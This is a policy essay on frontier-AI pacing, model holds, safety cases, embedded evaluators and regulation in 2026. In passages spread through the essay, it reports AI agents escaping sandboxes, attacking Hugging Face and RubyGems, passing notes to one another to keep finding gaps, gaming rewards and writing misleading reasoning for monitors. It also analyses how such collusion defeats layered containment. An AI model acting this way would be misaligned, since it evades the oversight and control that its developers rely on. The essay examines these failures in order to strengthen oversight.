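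Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the hold, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before the share sale, so its newest products were already on the market when it announced the hold. Outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up, because they can't see what it would otherwise have sold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. When a hold is voluntary, the company makes that decision itself, and it loses money every week it waits.

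### What four to seven months can buy

A restriction on one model loses most of its value once people can get a similar model elsewhere. Amodei says leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first score in the British AI Security Institute's simulated attack. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could still filter requests and close accounts. An open-weight model with the same ability would make the restriction permanently ineffective, because people could run it without those controls.

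In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail the best models by about four months. In July the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for hacking tasks. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, but this is a different comparison because not every Chinese model is open. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos Preview, defenders had a head start that began on 7 April and would end between early August and early November, when anyone could download an equivalent.

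How much that time helps depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose a repair is ready on the first day, and half of the remaining unrepaired machines install it every *h* months. After *m* months, the share of machines still exposed is 2^(−*m*/*h*).

| Time for half the remaining machines to install a repair | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
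| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show why people can disagree about whether a few months is enough. Four months is nearly enough for software that updates quickly, but even after seven months, most of the old hospital equipment that nobody has time to update is still exposed.

In practice, the software's maker needs time to find the flaw and write a repair. If that takes two months, a four-month gap leaves only two months to install the repair, and in the middle row 71% of machines are still exposed at the end. Finding 10,000 flaws also creates a queue, since someone has to confirm each one and repair it without breaking anything else, and for open-source software that person may be a volunteer. Publishing a repair also lets attackers compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was, so an owner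 who never installs the repair may be worse off than before.

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restriction delays the spread of an ability by only a few months, that is too short to rely on, and the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having it. A single discovery that makes models cheaper to train could shorten the delay, and a society that had counted on restriction would then suffer more. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for reporting flaws in more than just technology companies' products.

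Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It expects that defending the world's computer systems will take years and that AI will advance substantially within months, so it values any head start. The best evidence that a head start helps is the 10,000 flaws its partners found in about eight weeks, although finding flaws only protects people once someone repairs them.

The two conclusions are compatible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. The months before an open equivalent appears are useful to a company like Apple or Google, but much less so to a hospital unless somebody uses the time to pay for new equipment and staff. Restriction also has to be repeated, because the next frontier model may find flaws that the last one missed, and there will again be limited time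 to fix them before an open model can find them too.

### Models that stay inside

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these people think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions a compromise in which companies would offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

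The employees worry about more than misuse. They say models trained by reinforcement learning get better at cheating for rewards, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

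Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on Axios, so the repetition doesn't make it more certain. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios did not name the employees. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there is a serious debate, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees take each side. Neither company disputed in its reply that the debate exists. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic's hold six days later makes the report more believable, although Amodei gave misuse as the reason, not models that deceive their makers.

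Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy its answers. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's agents had already shown this in July. Keeping it internal also leaves fewer people to notice faults. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it.

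A secret model gives defenders no head start unless its developer tells them what it can do. If one company keeps its model secret and a less careful rival later releases a similar one, hospitals and software makers will learn about the danger at the same time as attackers. In this respect, Project Glasswing was clearly better than saying nothing.

Restrictions on a model burden ordinary users even when they can still use it. Fable 5 passed questions on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to an older, weaker model, and Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that this angered many developers. Anthropic acknowledged complaints that the safeguards were too broad. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later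 administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Developers can share some of a model's benefits without releasing it. A mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a version of Claude that the public can't use. Daily Sabah also reports that one of OpenAI's internal models contributed to proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model, and they are still debating the one for the Riemann hypothesis. A small business that wants help with its accounts doesn't benefit in this way, because it needs to use the model itself.

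Holding models back also leaves the strongest ones with the companies that made them. Parekh calculates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in 36 hours, about ten times as many as a $200-a-month subscription would allow in the same time. The companies would therefore have an advantage even if everyone used the same model, and it grows when they keep the better model and use it to build the next one. Mint reports that Anthropic made Fable 5's answers about advanced AI development less useful to hinder developers who might build powerful tools without similar safeguards. This restriction also hinders Anthropic's competitors, though it may well be prudent.

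## What caution asks of developers

The decision to release a model comes too late to prevent harm during training, testing and internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face. People who want more caution therefore think developers should have to justify going ahead before they start a large training run, and again before their own staff use the model.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, acknowledged in September that the industry's older safety policies, though they served their purpose, dealt mainly with releasing finished models rather than developing them.

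OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages of development. Models train and run in sandboxes during research, then employees use them for practical work, and finally the public gets them. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment so that staff can find the gaps first.

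This is closer to how governments treat reactors and high-containment laboratories than to how an app developer works. But unlike a reactor operator, which gets its permit from a regulator, OpenAI grants itself permission, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

### Thresholds in company policies

Most frontier companies have a written safety policy built around capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises certain safeguards once a model has it. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to predict when a model will gain the ability.

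OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies thresholds to three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deployment. It reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and only then does the policy also require safeguards during development. The internal model that did most of the damage in July 2026 was at work two months before OpenAI first rated any model Critical.

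Thresholds also depend on tests that detect the ability, and frontier models are hard to test. They depend, too, on the company's willingness to keep its promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's internal safety group makes recommendations but management decides. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not increase.

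Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a company stops alone while equally advanced rivals carry on, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from firms that may be less careful. But the new policy releases Anthropic from its pledge when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

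### An argument before the training run

Besides setting thresholds for concern, a company can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to begin. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have used safety cases for decades. Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes one before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to improve a frontier model's abilities substantially.

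On 29 September the company published three-part guidelines for these arguments, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises.

Alignment training is meant to prevent the model from learning bad habits. Developers should clean up their tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, and make sure cheating never earns a reward. They should measure how often the model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further progress. Automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought. Otherwise, the model could earn a higher score by writing innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, which would make its chain of thought useless for monitoring.

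Under the guidelines, developers should also check containment by attacking their own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training and by testing every service the model could reach, including any that stores copies of web pages. In July, the agents escaped through a shared service of roughly this kind.

The third part is monitoring. A live system should catch nearly all misbehaviour, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards. On 27 June OpenAI had an alarm and staff on call, but the staff advised that the test could continue, so the automatic pause may be the most useful of these measures.

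The strength of the argument depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that agents try to escape in 1% of runs, the sandbox fails against 1% of attempts, and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 of runs, or one in 100,000. A test with 50,000 agents would then probably have none. Now suppose that the first agent to find a gap posts it on a message board, as agents did in July. The sandbox then fails against nearly every later attempt, the rate rises to about one in 1,000, and the same test has around 50 unnoticed escapes. A safety case that multiplies small numbers could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 even if each number was right at the start.

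OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they improve. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. The November post partly fills that gap with reviews between stages and a promise to monitor every internal deployment that uses tools.

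### Pauses and pacing in 2026

Employees raised the idea of pacing in a letter in July 2026, and OpenAI made the first large pause in August. Axios reported that it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

In his 12 September essay on pacing, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it well. Altman agreed with the general idea, writing that progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be.

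Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much companies could do without the government. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need an exemption from American antitrust law. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), OpenAI had asked legislators whether a joint pause would break the law. Altman then said companies could start without an exemption or legislation, and needed the government mainly for international coordination. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, supported slowing down as long as no small group of organisations controlled the mechanism.

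Later that month OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This happened two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had good reason to watch for such gaps. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved separately the following week.

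Both of OpenAI's pauses followed something going wrong. When Amodei presented Anthropic's steps on 30 November, he said no incident lay behind its decision to delay pretraining. According to WPXI, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Anthropic also moved staff to safety. It will try out a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make future models more capable.

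Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and the first threshold would concern whether they can still reliably monitor the model. The proposal would also limit how far AI may exceed people, though this limit could rise as safeguards improve.

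OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide where a model stands. Perplexity is *e* raised to the model's average pretraining error, which is the mean of −log *p* over many pieces of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely ones, and a lower figure means a better model. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a model can't improve its score by finding a loophole in a task. But figures from two companies are comparable only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how they split it into pieces. Perplexity may also miss much of what models learn later, in reinforcement learning, which is where the July agents picked up their habits.

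OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time, despite their competitive sensitivity, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Both are still proposals, and the companies have not said what result would make them stop at the first threshold.

### How much embedded evaluators can see

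Most of these promises are hard to check from outside. Amodei says the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing is to have embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company. In September he promised them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Altman pledged to match the commitment.

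Anthropic came fairly close to keeping its promise with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

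Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's November study of Anthropic's pace.

Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It also notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that assessors should not have significant other business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do good work, but readers of its findings will have reason to wonder what it left out.

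OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are much narrower than Altman's pledge.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
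| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with a list of approved staff to talk to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published on internal-only models |
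| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how such limits work in practice. Its team of six will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

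Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, the group that traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. She objects that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. She says employees tell investigators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

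Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to a company under investigation having the final say over much of what investigators see. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but they also worked closely on the outside investigation of the July attack and know what it required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why the company was bargaining over small improvements in access at all, given Altman's public commitment.

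A more serious gap for pacing is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their instructions don't cover this, although the projects could still find a badly behaved model.

Even with full access, there would still be too few reviewers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He says large banks get teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of practice, while METR's six must read the large volume of documents available to an employee and also design their own tests. The July investigators had the same difficulty. Six people who can look wherever they like are still a considerable deterrent, because staff can't know which documents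 they will read.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial. A delay that long matters a great deal to a company's position in such a close race, but it has much less effect on the speed of AI progress.

A single delay pushes back every later date by at most the length of the delay. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes that length about 22% shorter on any later day than it would have been without the delay. Task length still doubles every four months, so people who respond to each new model get no more time between models.

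A wait in every generation does change the rate. Suppose that each generation of models takes *g* days to build and multiplies capability by *m*. Capability then doubles every

*T* = *g* · ln 2 / ln *m*

days. If the company also waits *w* days in each generation and nothing else changes, the same gain takes *g* + *w* days, and the doubling time becomes *T*(1 + *w*/*g*).

With *g* at 120 days and a doubling in each generation, the results are as follows.

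| Policy | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Time needed to fall a full year behind the original schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 4 months | 64 times | never |
| One six-week delay | 4 months | about 50 times | never |
| 14 days in every generation | about 4.5 months | about 41 times | 9.6 years |
| 60 days in every generation | 6 months | 16 times | 3 years |
| 90 days in every generation | 7 months | about 11 times | 2.3 years |

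The 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time by 12%, the 60-day wait by 50% and the 90-day wait by 75%. After three generations, a little over a year, the 14-day wait has added as much time as the six-week delay, and after that it adds more. But the 14-day wait would take almost a decade to add the extra year that Amodei hopes for. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. To cancel a doubling, a company would have to wait 120 days per model in this example, as long as it takes to build one.

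These figures are upper limits, because they assume that all progress stops during the wait. Anthropic's rule covers only using the new model in capabilities research, so its researchers can keep working with the previous one. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would equal 11.7 days with the new one. The company would lose only 2.3 days per generation, and the doubling time would grow by about 2%.

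The formula also assumes that companies don't respond to the rule. A company could prepare experiments during the wait and run them all on the fifteenth day, or make fewer and larger jumps so that it waits less often. But if AI shortens the time it takes to build a model, a fixed wait has more effect. With *g* at 60 days, a 14-day wait adds 23%. The calculation also describes only one company, and the frontier slows only if its rivals wait too.

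Besides slowing progress, the two-week wait gives staff time to examine a new model before it starts writing code for its successor and could pass on a hidden fault. Amodei describes the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks may not be long enough for the examination, since OpenAI's agents left notes for one another for nearly ten weeks before an alarm exposed them.

### Two companies that would both prefer to wait

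Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 units of profit. If they move at the same pace, each gets 5. If one rushes while the other waits, the one that rushes gets 8 and the other gets 2. Rushing also makes accidents more likely, and an accident hurts both companies, because customers lose trust and governments impose rules on everyone. Assume that each company that rushes costs itself and its competitor 2 units each.

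| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A rushes | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Company A does better by rushing whether B waits (6 instead of 5) or rushes (1 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both rush and get 1 each, even if neither is greedy or reckless. Both would have preferred that they both wait and get 5 each.

Promises alone don't help, because each company has a reason to break its promise and to suspect that the other will. Verification helps if the race goes on for some time. Suppose there are ten rounds, and A waits until it finds out that B is rushing, then rushes in every remaining round. If B waits throughout, it gets 50. If B cheats and A needs *k* rounds to notice, B gets 6 in each of those rounds and 1 in each of the others, or 10 + 5*k*. B gains by cheating only if *k* is more than 8. If an evaluator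 catches B after one round, B gets 15 instead of 50.

In this example, A has to be able to see what B does and to catch up. If one round's lead were enough to win the whole market, B would cheat and accept the consequences. The companies are reluctant to stop alone in large part because they fear that outcome. A known final round also encourages cheating, because nobody can punish it afterwards.

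OpenAI's account of its position resembles the one-round table. It says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI argues that shared standards are essential to keep more cautious developers from being put at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for common rules, but any company can also use it as an excuse to do little until those rules exist.

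Amodei thinks competition can reward caution. In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice soon afterward. In the table, this would raise the payoff for waiting. If recruits and customers added 2 to that payoff, both companies would wait even without verification. His evidence is an employer's anecdote, and the incentive is probably stronger for practices that are easy to adopt than for delays that make a company lose its lead.

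An outsider can't easily verify a delay either. Anthropic's announcement that pretraining will start in January describes a delay only if it would otherwise have started in November, and the public has never seen the schedule. Nor can the public tell whether a model is missing because the company held it back, ran short of chips or made a mistake. Evaluators with good access could check plans and training records, and METR has already examined records of the computing power that Anthropic used. Such checks would settle whether Anthropic kept its word, but Anthropic still wouldn't know what OpenAI is doing unless OpenAI's evaluators had similar access and were allowed to report what they found.

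Rivals abroad make the problem harder. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. That leaves time for some caution, but not for repeated long delays unless Chinese developers slow down or the gap grows.

### What the companies gain from slowing down

Some critics suspect that slowing AI development would benefit the companies proposing it. In *Frontier Overhangs*, from his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern about safety is genuine. But he thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes would also ease several business problems that have built up because models improve so fast.

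One of those problems concerns the scaffold, the software around a model. Thompson had argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would earn large profits because agents work best when one company makes both the model and its scaffold. He has since become less sure, partly because Microsoft now runs models from several companies in the same scaffold and customers can switch between them. A slower race would give the leading companies more time to build products that people can't easily replace.

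Albergotti (2026) makes a blunter claim in his headline, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*. He suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic was about two months from selling its shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. On the day he announced the training delay, the shares rose 15.9%. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

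A cautious policy can be good even if it benefits the company that adopts it. Airlines profit from passengers' trust in aviation safety, but that is no reason to inspect fewer aircraft. The commercial argument is more useful for deciding which promises to check, because a company that benefits from slowing down will tend to choose the kinds of caution that hurt it least or hurt its rivals more. By that measure, the six-week delay is fairly good evidence of sincerity, since it set back only Anthropic while its rivals were free to continue. The 14-day wait is weaker evidence, because researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

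Companies also decide where their own rules apply. Anthropic judges which models "advance the frontier". OpenAI chooses which models count as its most capable, and its policy lets it relax a requirement in response to a rival. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after their calls to slow down. These releases don't strictly contradict the calls, since slowing down doesn't mean stopping. But a commitment that is compatible with almost any release schedule is hard to rely on, because a company could do nearly anything without breaking it.

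Somebody has to define these exemptions, and the companies know their models better than anyone else. They could make the exemptions less suspicious by writing them down before each training run and letting evaluators publish any departure from them. Clear definitions would also help honest companies show that they had kept a costly promise.

### The view that this is far too little

thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes nearly all of these steps and considers them nowhere near sufficient. Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which a leading company draws others towards better practice. Mowshowitz replies that the same company also draws them towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Anthropic's best practice is "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the bargain is a bad one. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can influence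 its rivals' safety practices without being in first place.

He also doubts that the instruments can force anyone to stop. A company could write a reassuring risk report if it wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic has already shown how by preparing one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and keeping another as its real policy. The major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests adds little unless a bad result has consequences. Without consequences, a company can train its next model even after an evaluator has accurately described a danger.

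The events of 2026 partly support this criticism. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a model after bad results in its own tests, so findings have sometimes changed what a company did. But in each case, the company itself decided that the results were bad enough to act on and when to resume.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or of how Amodei would discover he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every developer, including the Chinese ones, took part. If Amodei would, his objection to a pause is mainly about rivals, and could in principle be resolved by verifying that they had paused. If he would not, the two men would still disagree, even with perfect verification, about whether anyone should build more powerful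 models now.

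## What caution asks of regulators

In 2026 AI companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume training a model, and not all of them slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every frontier company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His critics disagree with him about what such a law should do, especially how early a government should step in.

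### Four approaches

A government can make whoever causes harm pay for it, make companies disclose what they are doing and let auditors check it, require approval before a company goes ahead, or help the rest of society withstand the harm.

Liability takes effect only after someone has been hurt. The victim has to show what the harm was, who caused it and, usually, that whoever caused it was careless. Liability is enough when all six assumptions of the ordinary product cycle hold, because the harm is then small enough to pay for and easy to trace. It also suits some of the harm AI does. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* calls it unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for everything its customers do with a model that almost every industry uses, but argues that the developer should be liable if a model escapes during testing and starts scamming people. By that standard,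 OpenAI should pay for any damage its agents did to Hugging Face and RubyGems.

Liability makes a company careful only if victims can identify it and it can afford to pay. Outsiders needed four months to trace the RubyGems attack. If victims trace one incident in four, the company expects to pay for a quarter of the harm it causes, unless courts award four times the damage. A company worth $50 billion that does $200 billion of damage can't pay for more than a quarter of it. Liability by itself is therefore too weak when failures spread.

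Disclosure and audits are necessary when testing doesn't show what a product will do, or when harm begins before release. In those cases, outsiders can't learn enough from the finished product without the company's records. A government needs little proof of danger to justify such rules, because developers can keep working under them. But companies write the plans they disclose, and an auditor can hardly catch a company breaking a vague commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

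Approval before release is justified when repairs would come too late or the maker can't withdraw the product. If harm could begin before release, approval has to come before training or internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* recommends an approval system, with assessments before deployment and licences for the most advanced models. Approval requires more evidence than any other approach, and that evidence has to come from tests. If the tests are unreliable, a regulator can still refuse a model that has shown a dangerous ability, but has no good way to certify that a model is safe.

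Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. It matters most when a fault spreads quickly, hits many organisations at once or comes from a model nobody can withdraw. Building it falls mostly to governments, hospitals, software makers and other possible victims, and they can start without knowing which model will cause harm.

| Approach | When it acts | Whom it binds | Evidence it needs | Assumption that has to fail |
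|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm | Whoever was at fault | Proof of harm, cause and usually carelessness | None |
| Disclosure and audit | During development and use | The developer | Little, since it produces evidence | Testing shows what the product will do, or harm begins at release |
| Approval | Before release, or before training | The developer | Tests of the model | Correction keeps up, or the maker can withdraw the product; for training, harm begins at release |
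| Resilience | Before and after harm | Mostly governments and possible victims | Knowledge of what is badly defended | Spread is gradual, failures stay local, or the maker can withdraw the product |

A government can combine liability with disclosure rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would keep ordinary liability for at least the next few years and require frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks.

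### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under its AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. If a model falls into the Act's systemic-risk class, mostly because of the computing used to train it, its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

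But the Act does not require approval before sale. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, but it is unclear whether the Act applies to models that stay inside a company. The Act's definition of a serious incident is also a problem, because legislators wrote it for AI systems, meaning finished applications, rather than for the models they are built on. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on that wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting rules.

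California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must cover risks from internal use, and companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The state therefore gets information about what happens inside the company, but it can't block a model. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with annual sales of $50 billion.

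New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely, including on internal use, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and puts them under the oversight of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent audits as well as disclosure. An audit can cover a company's internal practices, but it does not give the state power to stop a training run.

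The federal government has a voluntary agreement instead of a law. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board are to check that these controls work.

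The Accord therefore covers training more clearly than the EU's law does, but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Technology companies' earlier promises give reason for doubt. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, reports that Meta repeatedly assured regulators about its privacy protections, yet failed to prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which affected 87 million users.

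| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Reach into training and internal use | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it | Notice may come during training; internal-only models uncertain | Yes, once it is on the market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Internal use, through disclosure | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Internal use, through disclosure | No |
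| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Internal practices, through audits | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Both, by promise | No |

### Congress and the White House

Congress still had no comprehensive AI law on 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the main obstacle, preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want one national standard because complying with different state rules is expensive, particularly for small firms. Many state legislators fear that a weak federal law would cancel their stronger ones.

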